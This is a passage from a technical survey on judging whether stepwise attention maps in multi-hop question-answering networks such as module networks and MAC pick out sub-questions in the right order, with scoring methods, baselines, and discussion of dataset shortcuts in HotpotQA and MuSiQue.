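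3. Add up the weights in each span. Step 1 puts 0.85 on the inner span and 0.15 on the outer. Step 2 puts 0.20 and 0.80 on them.
4. Compare these totals with uniform attention, which gives a span its share of the words. The inner span would get 12/18, or 0.67, without any focus at all, so 0.85 is only 1.3 times its share. The outer span would get 0.33, so 0.80 is 2.4 times its share.
5. Calculate each span's average step, weighting each step number by the attention the span receives there. For the inner span this is (1 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.20) / (0.85 + 0.20) = 1.19. For the outer span it is (1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.80) / (0.15 + 0.80) = 1.84. The inner span comes first, as required.
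6. Compare each row with the document map for the same step. The first should centre on Shirley Temple's name and the second on her government position.

The ratios in the fourth stage are capped at different levels, because even with all the weight in a row, the inner span could reach only 1.5 times its share, while the outer span could reach 3 times. Comparing the average weight per word avoids this problem. In step 1, the average inner word gets 2.8 times the weight of the average outer word, and in step 2 the average outer word gets 8 times the weight of the average inner one. Step 2 is still more sharply focused, but step 1 looks better by this measure than by its ratio of 1.3.

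The average step is useful for comparing many maps, but it can't replace the comparison with uniform attention. If step 1 were completely uniform and step 2 stayed the same, the averages would be 1.23 for the inner span and 1.71 for the outer. The inner sub-question would still seem to come first, even though neither step focused attention on it.

Idle rows can also distort the average. If a third, idle step put 0.90 on the inner span, the averages would become 2.03 for the inner span and 1.95 for the outer, and the order would reverse, so idle rows have to be removed before averaging. The average also doesn't show when the model returns to a span, since equal attention at steps 1 and 3 gives the same result as attention at step 2 alone.

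Even a clean result on this question could mean only that the network always moves from right to left, because the inner sub-question is at the end of the sentence. Rewording the question as "The woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell held what government position?" tests this. The inner sub-question is now at the beginning but must still be answered first. If the map then shows the sub-questions in the opposite order, the network was following word position.

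### Where the reading is ambiguous

Some words belong to two sub-questions. "The woman" describes the person to find in the first lookup and also stands where her name would go in the second. Moving these two words to the outer span lowers the inner span's step 1 total from 0.85 to 0.74 and raises the outer span's step 2 total from 0.80 to 0.87. The average step becomes 1.15 for the inner span and 1.77 for the outer span, so the order doesn't depend on where the words are assigned. If it did, the map would be too ambiguous to support a claim about order.

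The words of one sub-question can also surround those of another. In Zhou and colleagues' example about John Hays Hammond's kid, the words for Profession are "what does" at one end and "do for a living" at the other. Attention to this single sub-question could look scattered because it falls on both ends of the sentence.

Parallel sub-questions can make a row of the map hard to interpret. In a map of the Derrickson and Wood question, one row might put 0.45 on each man's name. The network could be looking up both nationalities at once, which is a reasonable method, or it could have failed to separate the two lookups. Two clear peaks in the document map, one on each man's nationality, would favour the first explanation.

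For questions with two named entities, Zhou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by running two copies of their network. On a question asking for a forward at the club Borussia Dortmund, one copy starts from the position and the other from the club, and the system adds their scores for each possible answer. Each branch has its own map, but the system must be given the starting entities in advance.

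Tree-shaped questions are harder still to read, because the rows form a list. Asking whether the director of one film was born before the director of another takes four lookups, and each director's name must come before that director's date of birth. Six of the 24 possible orders are valid, and the list of rows doesn't show which name led to which date. In module networks, a reader can work this out from the module names and the stack, since Compare takes the last two results. MAC has an optional set of weights over its earlier steps, which would show which intermediate results a step uses.

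By these counts, a random order would pass the order test a quarter of the time on the question about directors and half the time on a two-hop bridge question. It would pass only one time in six on a three-hop chain, so longer chains are more informative.

When a network has more steps than the question has hops, the reader has to decide which rows of the map belong together. *Found a Reason for me?* (2021), a paper about locating the image regions behind answers, prints a four-step MAC map for a question about a green item of furniture. The first two steps attend to "What", the third to "item of" and the fourth to "green". The first two steps could be idle, or they could be establishing what kind of answer the question needs. The paper concludes that the network doesn't use "furniture", but the map can't support this conclusion because MAC's encoder mixes context into each word's vector,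 so the vector for "of" may contain information about "furniture".

The same paper scores each network by whichever step best matches the correct image region. This is a reasonable test of whether the network ever finds the region, but it doesn't measure order, and a network with more steps has more chances to match. A reader who looks through 12 rows for one that fits each sub-question has the same problems. Deciding in advance how to group the rows prevents them.

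### Published maps

Jiang and Bansal (2019) show four question maps. In the Corliss Archer map, attention begins on "who portrayed Corliss Archer in" and then moves to "What government position was held by". They conclude from these maps that the controller can accurately identify sub-questions in the correct order.

They chose the four examples at random, which is better than picking the most attractive ones, but the controller had probably trained on these questions. Four maps are also too few to show how often the pattern holds. If only 80% of a network's maps looked right, four random ones would all look right about 41% of the time. Ivison's maps from his MAC network often did not follow the expected path.

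Hudson and Manning (2018) mapped MAC's attention over the words of questions about CLEVR images. They report that attention usually falls on words for concrete objects or on structural words such as "or", "and" and "how many", and that the network tends to work backwards from the end of the question. CLEVR questions often name the starting object last, so this is often the correct order, but a network whose attention always moved from right to left, regardless of the question, would show the same pattern.

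In some of the maps, the first steps focus on "many" or "or". Hudson and Manning interpret this as the network identifying which operation to perform. That is plausible, but counting is the last operation in a counting question, so these maps would fail a strict order test. It is fairest to put operation words in a span of their own and apply the order test only to the lookups. The maps may also not represent the network behind the main results, because several come from versions with three, four or six steps instead of 12.

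In *Question-Aware Memory Network for Multi-hop Question Answering in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), the map runs left to right from "mother" to "father" to "religious belief", which matches the chain of facts from Archduke Johann of Austria to Maria Louisa of Spain to Charles III of Spain to Catholicism. But the map is a single example that the researchers chose.

This network also shows why row labels need checking. For its first query, it weights the question's words by comparing them with a summary of the question. After each hop, it compares the words with the facts it has just read and uses the new weights to build the next query. A row computed at the end of hop 1 therefore guides hop 2. Labelling it as step 1 would shift the whole map by one hop, so a reader should label each row by the lookup it guides.

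Researchers still interpret stepwise maps in much the same way, though recent examples often use images. *Step-CoT* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, prints seven maps in which attention narrows from the whole image to a specific lesion, and calls this sequence "direct, interpretable evidence" of multi-step reasoning. The maps show where attention goes and in what order, but not whether the last step needed the other six to find the lesion. Testing that would require changing the earlier steps and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

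## Comparing the map with known decompositions and human judgement

To measure how often a network attends to the right sub-question at the right step, we need to score its maps on hundreds of questions, since a few printed examples are not enough. Each question needs a reference decomposition made by someone who hasn't seen the maps, and we need to compare the network's score with what it could get by luck or by a simple habit. Even a high score would show only that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

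### Sources of a reference decomposition

CLEVR's programs are exact, since each question was generated from its program. They list the operations in order, and running them gives the objects that each operation should find. But a program doesn't mark which words of the question correspond to each operation, so a researcher has to match them, for instance by looking for the colour or shape specified in an operation.

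Wolfson and colleagues introduced their decomposition notation with Break, a dataset of 83,978 questions, including 10,575 from HotpotQA. The annotators saw only the question. They could write steps using only its words or their inflected forms, a short list of function words, and references to earlier steps, so most words in a step come from the question. Experts judged 97.4% of 500 sampled decompositions correct.

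Two correct decompositions of the same question can differ in length and order. For "Show me all the flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday", Wolfson and colleagues give one with five steps and one with three. The first applies the Thursday condition before the airline condition, and the second reverses that order. Each condition refers to the result of the step before it, so the references impose an order that the question doesn't require. An order test on Break should skip pairs of steps that only filter the same set.

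The number of steps also depends on how detailed the decomposition is. In Break's detailed notation, the Derrickson and Wood question has five steps, because naming each man is a separate step. The HotpotQA questions in Break use a coarser version that merges such steps, so the steps are closer to hops. As *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, Break doesn't include the correct answers to intermediate steps. Break can therefore help show whether attention fell on "who portrayed Corliss Archer", but not whether the network then found the right person.

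Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by joining single-hop questions, partly to guard against shortcuts. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and a supporting paragraph for each hop. The sub-questions are separate sentences in which a placeholder such as #1 stands for an earlier answer, so a researcher still has to match their words to the full question.

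The development set has 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions, which a network is less likely to order correctly by luck than two-hop questions. Each question's sub-questions form one of six graph shapes, and some shapes are much more common than others. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) took 512 three-hop questions from the training set, of which 437 had one shape and 75 the other. Shapes can differ in how many pairs of sub-questions have a fixed order, so it is best to report order scores separately for each shape.

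For location, the most convenient reference comes from *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019). Its system, DecompRC, cuts a multi-hop question into single-hop questions and answers them. For a bridge question, annotators clicked on the first word of the inner sub-question, its last word and its head word, the noun for the thing to find. In the Corliss Archer question these would be "the", "Tell" and "woman". DecompRC copies the span and changes the article to "which", giving "which woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell". It then replaces the span in the original question with a placeholder to get "What government position was held by ANS".

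Min and colleagues trained a pointer model to find these points from only 400 annotated questions. Half were bridge questions. The other half were intersection questions, which ask for something that meets two independent conditions and need two points instead of three. BERT turns the question's words into vectors, which form the rows of a matrix U, and the model computes

Y = softmax(UW)

where the learned matrix W has one column per point. The entry Yᵢⱼ is the probability that word i is point j. The model then chooses the positions with the highest product of probabilities, keeping them in left-to-right order.

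On 50 bridge questions, DecompRC's answers had an F1 of 65.4 when the spans came from a pointer model trained on 200 bridge annotations, 69.4 when the model was trained on 400, and 70.4 when people marked the spans. A pointer model could therefore supply reference spans for thousands of questions. But this experiment compared only the answers, so anyone using the model this way should check a sample of its spans by hand.

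Human spans also overrepresent clear cases, because annotators skipped ambiguous questions. Even in the questions they kept, a sub-question can be too vague by itself. One HotpotQA question asks which animal races annually for a national title as part of a post-season college football game. Its inner sub-question is "Which post-season NCAA Division I Football Bowl Subdivision college football game?", but the paragraphs mention several such games. It would be sensible for a network to attend to "animal races" in step 1 as well, but doing so would lower its score against the human spans.

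Some multi-hop questions can't be divided into separate words for each hop. "What country is the Selun located in?" takes two hops, because one paragraph places the mountain in the canton of St. Gallen and another places the canton in Switzerland, but no words in the question describe the canton. In questions about a "paternal grandmother", two hops share a single phrase. A location test should exclude such questions.

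| Source | Words of each sub-question | Intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR programs | Not marked | Yes, as sets of objects |
| Break | Mostly copied from the question | No |
| MuSiQue | In separately worded sub-questions | Yes |
| DecompRC annotations | Marked as spans | No |

### Scores for location and order

The simplest location score is attention mass, the total weight a step puts on the span it should attend to. In the invented map of the Corliss Archer question, step 1 puts 0.85 on the inner span and step 2 puts 0.80 on the outer span, so the mean is 0.825. When two spans cover the whole question, uniform attention always has a mean of 0.5, because the spans' shares of the words add up to one. With k spans, the mean is 1/k. This makes the mean easier to compare across questions than a single step's mass.

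Swapping the two rows lowers the mean to 0.175. This score therefore mixes location with order, and a map that separates the sub-questions perfectly but in reverse order would get zero. To test location alone, a researcher can match the steps to the sub-questions in whichever way gives the highest total, then score order separately. Choosing the best match also raises the score of a random map, so the baseline needs the same matching. One such baseline shuffles the weights among the words within each row and repeats the matching.

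*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) used attention mass in this way for images. For each operation in a CLEVR program, it added up the attention inside the boxes around the correct objects. MAC's steps don't correspond to the program's operations, so each operation was scored using the MAC step that fitted it best. This again leaves order untested.

Another option is span F1, which first turns a row into a set of selected words. Precision is the share of selected words that are in the correct span, recall is the share of the span's words that the row selects, and F1 is

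2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A natural rule is to select every word whose weight exceeds the uniform share of 1/18, or about 0.056. Suppose each phrase in the invented map divides its weight evenly among its words. For step 1, the rule then selects "who", "portrayed", "Corliss" and "Archer". All four are correct, but the span has 12 words, so recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50. Selecting all 18 words of the question would give a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

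An unfocused row scores higher on span F1 than a well-focused one, because span F1 penalises a network for ignoring words like "in" and "the", which it may not need. Mass is a better measure for attention weights, and span F1 is better suited to comparing spans with spans, such as a pointer model's output with an annotator's.

The order score measures pairwise agreement. Among pairs of sub-questions where one needs the other's answer, directly or through a chain, it is the share that the map puts in the right order, based on each span's average step. Ties count as half. The Corliss Archer question has one such pair, and a three-hop chain has three. The two nationality lookups in the Derrickson and Wood question don't form a pair, since they can come in either order. Break has enough questions for this test, since 48% of its 2,765 HotpotQA development questions, or about 1,330, use the result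 of one lookup in another and so have a forced order.

### Rules that need no model

Shuffling the steps gives the weakest baseline for order. On 1,000 two-hop questions, shuffling would nearly always give an agreement between 0.47 and 0.53. A network that scored 0.60 would clearly beat this baseline, but so might a network that always moves its attention in one direction.

The Corliss Archer question shows how well such a habit can score. The rule "second half first" spreads step 1 evenly over the last nine words and step 2 over the first nine, without using training, documents or the meaning of any word. All nine words in step 1 belong to the inner sub-question, so its mass is 1.00. Six of the nine words in step 2 belong to the outer sub-question, so its mass is 0.67. The mean mass is 0.833, slightly higher than the invented map's 0.825. The average step is 1.25 for the inner span and 2.00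 for the outer span, so the order is also correct.

It would fail on many other questions. The table shows fixed rules applied to four bridge questions, the last two slightly reworded. It also includes a rule that starts at the end of the sentence farther from the question word ("what", "who") and moves towards that word.

| Question | Left to right | Right to left | Towards the question word |
|---|---|---|---|
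| The Corliss Archer question | Wrong | Right | Right |
| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 2014 S/S is the first album of a boy group that was formed by who? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The actress who played Pearl Gallagher also voices a cartoon character that debuted in what year? | Right | Wrong | Right |

The last rule works because the question word belongs to the final sub-question, and English tends to put the description of the bridge entity away from the question word. Four examples are too few to show how often this holds, but the rule is easy to run on a whole dataset. If a network's order score is no higher than the rule's, the maps give no evidence that the network learned anything about order beyond this regularity of English.

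That would not make the maps worthless, since people also use grammar to work out which part of a question to answer first. But the evidence that the network separates the sub-questions would then have to come from where the maps divide the question. A rule based on halves puts "the woman who" in the wrong half, and it does worse as the two sub-questions become more unequal in length. A network that separates them should change its focus near the boundary, wherever that falls. The most useful test questions are those on which the simple rules disagree with the reference, and the scores on those should appear separately.

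### The layout match

Jiang and Bansal counted matches over their development set, but they compared modules rather than words. They gave every bridge question the expert layout Find, Relocate, and comparison questions either Find, Find, Compare or Find, Relocate, Compare. They took the module with the highest weight at each step and checked whether the whole sequence matched the expert layout. It matched for up to 99.9% of bridge questions and 68.6% of comparison questions with yes/no answers. The BERT version matched for 99.9% and 96.9%, even though only Find, Find, Compare counted as correct for its comparison questions.

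These percentages contain no information about which words the network attended to. The module weights at a step don't depend on that step's attention, so scrambling the words in the last row would not change the layout.

Matching the expert layouts doesn't require decomposing the question either. Jiang and Bansal assigned the layouts using HotpotQA's label for the question type, so a network only has to recognise the type. A program that always chose Find, Relocate would match on 100% of bridge questions. One that chose Find, Find, Compare whenever a question began with a word like "were", "is" or "did" would probably match on most of the yes/no comparisons.

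The bridge result may even count against a detailed reading of the layouts. HotpotQA's "bridge" label includes intersection questions, such as the one about the Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". In a sample of 184 multi-hop questions, Min and colleagues classed 47% as strict bridge questions and 23% as intersections. By those figures, about a third of the questions with a Find, Relocate label need no bridge entity, and two independent lookups would suit them at least as well. A network that matches the label 99.9% of the time uses the same layout for nearly all of them, so its layout reflects HotpotQA's labels more closely than the structure of the individual question.

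The figures for comparison questions cover only some of them. In HotpotQA's full development set, 458 comparison questions have yes/no answers and 1,029 have other answers, such as the name of the older of two people. The controller also trained on the development questions, as it had for the published maps.

The result still has some value because the network learned to treat yes/no comparisons differently from other questions without being given layouts during training. This supports reading the module names as labels for rows, but not the claim that the attention in those rows picks out sub-questions.

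### Maps from a MAC network on HotpotQA

Ivison's 2020 thesis is a useful comparison because it applies a different network with question attention to the same dataset. He replaced one layer of a standard HotpotQA network with MAC cells, usually two, and showed their attention maps for four questions. He had expected readable maps like those Hudson and Manning found on CLEVR, but reports that he did not find them.

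On the Derrickson and Wood question, he expected the two cells to focus on one name each. The maps change between cells but never focus on "Ed Wood". The document attention doesn't help much, since it falls on nationalities, mainly "American", in both cells. The missing name could be present in the vector of a neighbouring word. But the MAC cells also gave no benefit on yes/no comparisons like this one, where answer F1 was 59.6 with them and 60.5 for the baseline network. On bridge questions, they raised it from 57.1 to 64.6.

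On the question about 2014 S/S, the network attends first to "formed by who" and then to the name of the album, the reverse of the expected order. A habit of moving from right to left would produce the same map, but the document attention suggests a sensible procedure. In the first cell it falls on the companies that formed South Korean boy groups, and in the second it concentrates on YG Entertainment, the correct answer. With only ten paragraphs, listing every candidate and then checking which one fits the album is easy. This map would score zero on pairwise agreement, though the network may have found the answer by elimination. The album's own paragraph also names YG Entertainment as the group's record label, so the network may not have needed two hops.

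Yet Ivison's network answers about as well as Jiang and Bansal's, so a network can evidently answer accurately even when its maps are hard to read. His two-cell version had an F1 of 63.02 on HotpotQA's development set, and theirs had 63.35. The data splits differ, because Jiang and Bansal tuned on one half of the development set and tested on the other. On test sets made in the same way, Ivison reports 63.81 for his network and 62.71 for theirs.

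It is harder to say why the two sets of maps look different. Jiang and Bansal's network has named modules and was trained with a bridge-entity label, while Ivison's had neither. He suggests that training the network to follow specific reasoning paths might make its maps easier to interpret. That fits the suspicion that the label produced part of the order in Jiang and Bansal's maps, but both studies show only four maps, and no experiment changed only the label and then scored the attention.

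Ivison also trained a version without the control unit, which computes question attention. Its F1 was 64.12, slightly higher than with the unit. On a harder version of HotpotQA with added misleading paragraphs, removing the unit lowered F1 from 67.44 to 65.43. So on the ordinary version, a network of this kind didn't need stepwise question attention to score as well. Since he retrained the network each time, these results don't show whether the original network used its question attention.

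### Recent quantitative tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 reports more measurements, but mostly of a different kind of attention. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) and *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* both add up the attention between blocks of a prompt and treat the whole question as one block, so their scores can't distinguish one sub-question from another.

*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a "bridge focus score", which measures how much attention runs from the question's tokens to the words in a document that lead to the next hop, for each attention head in a transformer. The method uses the highest-scoring heads to decide what to retrieve next. But the score is an average over all the question's tokens, so it also doesn't show which of those tokens the attention came from.

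In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a location score. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, a set of passages followed by a three- or four-hop question from MuSiQue. They had chosen eight of the model's 1,152 heads using separate, automatically generated questions. At every word of the MuSiQue question, they measured how much of each chosen head's output came from mentions of each entity in the passages. If the heads resolve each sub-question at its own words, a bridge entity should score highest at the words that describe it.

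It did so 2.2 to 2.7 times as often as the length of the description predicts. A question-attention map needs the same correction for span length. Liu and colleagues also checked the reverse direction, by finding which entity scored highest at a given description. At the second hop of three-hop questions, it was the correct bridge entity 64.0% of the time, against 34.0% by chance. At the third hop of four-hop questions, it was correct 53.5% of the time, against 23.0% by chance. Both results are well above chance, but someone who read the entity off a single description would often be wrong.

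This attention runs from the question's words to the passages, whereas a controller's attention is a set of weights over the question's words. The model also processes all the hops in one pass, so the attention map has no rows for reasoning steps, and the test doesn't measure order. But it does show that claims about location can be tested against a proper baseline on hundreds of questions, which was never done for the published maps from module networks and MAC.

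### What people learned from the displays

Comparing a map with a reference decomposition doesn't test whether people can understand the map. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2018 by comparing Stack-NMN with a 12-step MAC network on CLEVR. In one task, people saw each step's image attention and most-attended words, along with the final answer, and rated how clearly they understood the network's reasoning from 1 to 4. In the other, the answer was hidden, and people predicted whether the network had answered correctly. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

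| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Accuracy at predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 ± 0.069 |
| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 ± 0.067 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 ± 0.069 |

People predicted failures least well for the network with the clearest display. Only the version without expert layouts has a 95% interval that excludes chance-level prediction. The gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN is 0.08, with an uncertainty of about 0.10, so it could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that Stack-NMN trained on expert layouts was much clearer than MAC, but its failures were not detectably easier to predict.

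Hu and colleagues suspected that this network was only imitating intuitive layouts. There is also a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the layouts to be misleading. A display can only help people predict failure if it looks different when the network fails, and in Stack-NMN the words and modules depend on the question alone. One of Hu and colleagues' examples asks whether there are any spheres to the left of a small gray block. A good plan is to find the block, move left and look for spheres. If the network then mistakes a cylinder for a sphere, the displayed plan is still correct, and only the image attention could reveal the mistake.

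Training on expert layouts makes tidy plans more common for both right and wrong answers. People would find these plans clear but learn little from them about whether a particular answer is right. Without expert layouts, the network may sometimes produce an odd plan for a question it can't handle, which would suggest to people that the answer could be wrong. Both explanations fit the results, and the study can't distinguish between them.

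The study can't isolate the effect of question attention either, since people saw the image attention as well. Separating the two would take different groups who saw only the attention over the words, only the attention over the image, or both. A group who saw the question and image without any attention maps would also help, because people might beat chance just by recognising a difficult question.

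## Checking that the question needs several steps

An attention map can match the reference decomposition perfectly even when the network didn't need to decompose the question. If one lookup is enough to answer it, the network can do that lookup in its second step and ignore the result of the first. Training on answers rewards this as much as two proper hops, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the network used the step shown in the map's first row.

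The Corliss Archer question has this problem. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out that only one actress in the question's ten HotpotQA paragraphs held a government position. A reader can find Shirley Temple's position by looking for an actress who held one, without using the film. A network could do the same even while its attention moved from "who portrayed" to "government position".

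Whether a question needs several steps therefore depends on the documents as well as the wording. Across all of Wikipedia, many actresses have held government posts, so the film is again needed to identify the right one.

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

A reasoning shortcut reaches the answer without at least one of the intended hops. To see how often HotpotQA allowed one, Min, Wallace and colleagues built a network that could not combine paragraphs. It ran BERT on the question and one paragraph at a time, producing a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then chose the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. It scored 67.08 F1, compared with 69.76 for the best multi-hop system in their comparison. When they cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word ("What government position was held" for the Corliss Archer question),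 F1 was still 52.13.

People could take shortcuts too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students had an F1 of 87.37 with all ten paragraphs. A different group, who did not see one of the two needed paragraphs, still had 82.06. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of bridge question | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs several hops | 27% |
| Needs one hop because the other paragraphs are weak competition | 35% |
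| Contains conditions that a reader can ignore | 26% |
| Was never a multi-hop question | 8% |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% |

The Corliss Archer question is in the second group. Better competing paragraphs could fix that group, but not the third. One question in the third group is which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary.

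Finding better irrelevant paragraphs was also difficult. Min, Wallace and colleagues replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their network rated likely to contain the answer, and its F1 fell to 46.84. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen in the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.10, although it still could not combine paragraphs. Paragraphs that lower one network's score therefore do not guarantee that a question needs two hops.

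Comparison questions were harder to answer by shortcut. The single-paragraph network performed near chance on questions such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively. But the lookups in these questions can come in either order, which makes them the least useful for testing order.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their network further, to one sentence at a time. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that the network doesn't need to connect the family to the company. The 57.2% probably overstates how many questions a single-hop system could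 answer, because picking the sentence is easier than picking the answer and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

### Adversarial documents

Before building their module network, Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions and devised a way to block it (*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, 2019). One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. No irrelevant document mentions a headquarters, so matching that word is enough to find the answer, Mumbai.

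To create a competing answer, they copied the document about the company, changed Mumbai to Delhi, and replaced the company's name with the title of an unrelated article. The copy describes a company headquartered in Delhi, but nothing connects that company to Warrier. They made four copies of each supporting document that contained the answer and used them to replace irrelevant documents. In a manual check of 50 examples, none of the fake answers was a valid answer to the full question. They left comparison questions unchanged.

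The table shows exact-match scores on the ordinary and adversarial versions of the development set, from this paper and from Jiang and Bansal's later paper on the module network.

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, after training on such documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Same, also trained to identify supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
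| Two-step network with question attention | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Module network | 50.13 | 44.70 | 49.25 |

The later paper compares the module network with the stronger baseline, which is in the second row. The baseline lost 9.12 points and the module network lost 5.43, which supports the view that the module network relied less on matching words near the answer. Jiang and Bansal go further and conclude that the module network was learning stronger compositional reasoning.

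The other rows make it harder to credit the question attention. The two-step network also computes attention over the question at each step, but it lost 12.97 points, more than the stronger baseline did. Removing its control unit lowered its adversarial score by only 2.25 points. Training on adversarial documents cut the module network's lead over the stronger baseline from 10.70 points to 4.60, so a network can learn to resist these documents without stepwise question attention.

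The experiment also doesn't test the maps. The main version of the module network computes its map from the question alone, so the map stayed the same even when an adversarial document changed the answer from right to wrong.

Ivison's results also show that a network can be robust without having readable maps. His two-cell network's F1 fell only from 63.02 to 58.39 on the adversarial documents, while his baseline's fell from 58.28 to 44.51. Yet the two-cell network's maps often failed to follow the expected path. The robustness was also erratic, since a four-cell version with almost the same ordinary score fell to 45.59.

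### Asking the sub-questions separately

Another check is to ask a network each sub-question by itself. This is how Tang and colleagues found the high failure rates described earlier, but their breakdown for each system is more informative. These are percentages of all 1,000 questions, counting only exact matches as correct:

| Full question right, and | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
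| Both sub-questions right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Only the first right | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Only the second right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Neither right | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The most common failure is to get the second sub-question right and the first wrong, as a system using a shortcut would. One question was when Guns N' Roses promoted a movie identified only by Arnold Schwarzenegger's role as an ex-detective from New York. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the movie alone, it chose True Lies instead of End of Days.

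This doesn't prove that the system took a shortcut. The full question mentions the band, which the first sub-question leaves out, and the document about the song names End of Days. The system could have used the band to identify the right film, then failed on the sub-question without that clue. The sub-questions are also shorter and simpler than HotpotQA questions, and a network can fail on unfamiliar wording.

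Some failures in the table are hard to explain as shortcuts. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and supplies the bridge entity, so a system that skipped the first hop should find it easy. Yet DFGN got the full question right and the second sub-question wrong in 17.2% of cases. Sensitivity to wording seems to explain those cases better. Conversely, a system that gets both sub-questions right may still have skipped one when it answered the full question.

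The evidence is stronger when the system doesn't have the document needed for the first hop. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a language model that received only a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, and the question "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" The model answered Hancock County, but when asked for Dismore's birthplace, it responded that the question was unanswerable. It probably matched the word "county", although it could have remembered the answer.

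### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue around a calculation. Suppose a network answers each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others, so it gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also take a shortcut, answering the last sub-question correctly without the earlier results, with probability r. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, answering every hop is more accurate on two-hop questions (0.81 against 0.70), but the shortcut is more accurate on four-hop questions (0.70 against 0.66). Adding hops therefore favors the shortcut unless r is also small.

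To keep r small, they started with single-hop questions from existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. They then hid that answer in the second question, for example by removing the name from "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They discarded the pair if trained networks could still answer the second question from ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. They also discarded pairs whose first question the networks could answer without any documents.

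Crowd workers combined the surviving questions into full questions, each of which came with 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant paragraphs had been supporting paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so a network could not recognise the useful ones by their style. The training questions shared no sub-questions, intermediate answers or supporting paragraphs with the test questions.

A network limited to one paragraph had an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA but 32.0 on MuSiQue. Its MuSiQue score would have been 59.2 without the filter for disconnected pairs, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. The score of 32.0 is still well above zero, so some shortcuts remain.

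### Filtering questions for language models

These filters are less effective for current language models, which may have memorized facts that a document was supposed to supply. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models by deleting the evidence for one hop at a time from questions they had answered correctly. On average, a deletion prevented a correct answer in only 27.4% of cases on MuSiQue and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Deleting a similar amount of background text made almost no difference to accuracy.

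The other questions may still need more than one step, despite the low percentages. If a model has memorized who played Corliss Archer, it can do that step without the documents and use them only for the next one. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures whether the model still gives the answer after the deletion, not whether it used a hop internally.

To make the evidence necessary, they gave the entities invented names and added complete competing chains. In one example, a man's son wrote a manuscript displayed at one museum, while his nephew wrote a manuscript displayed at another. Finding a museum is therefore not enough to answer a question about the son's manuscript. On a sample of 73 MuSiQue questions, rewriting the correct chain raised the share of deletions that blocked the answer from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the competing chains raised it to 91.3%. Across all 790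 rewritten questions, the share was 94.4%.

Yun and colleagues also use invented entities, with a competing chain that branches off at each hop. Neither of the two models they tested without documents answered any question exactly, which confirms that the new names prevent recall. With the documents, exact match for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 34.96 on the original chains to 24.77 with invented entities, and to 19.30 when competing chains were added. These lower scores show only that the questions are harder, so deletion is still needed to test whether correct answers depend on every hop.

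Questions asked without documents need a different filter. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore removed questions whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, and questions a model could guess without the starting entity. By their analysis, 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset were prone to shortcuts.

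Other recent benchmarks rely more on inspection. The filter in *BRIDGE* (2026), a long-document benchmark, includes a language model that flags "single-hop shortcuts". This takes less work than deletion but depends on the model detecting the shortcuts. *Omanic* (2026) provides sub-questions and intermediate answers for 967 four-hop questions, so researchers can test each hop separately.

### A procedure for choosing test questions

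Shortcuts depend on the model, so these tests should use the same network as the maps. For the Corliss Archer question, they would be:

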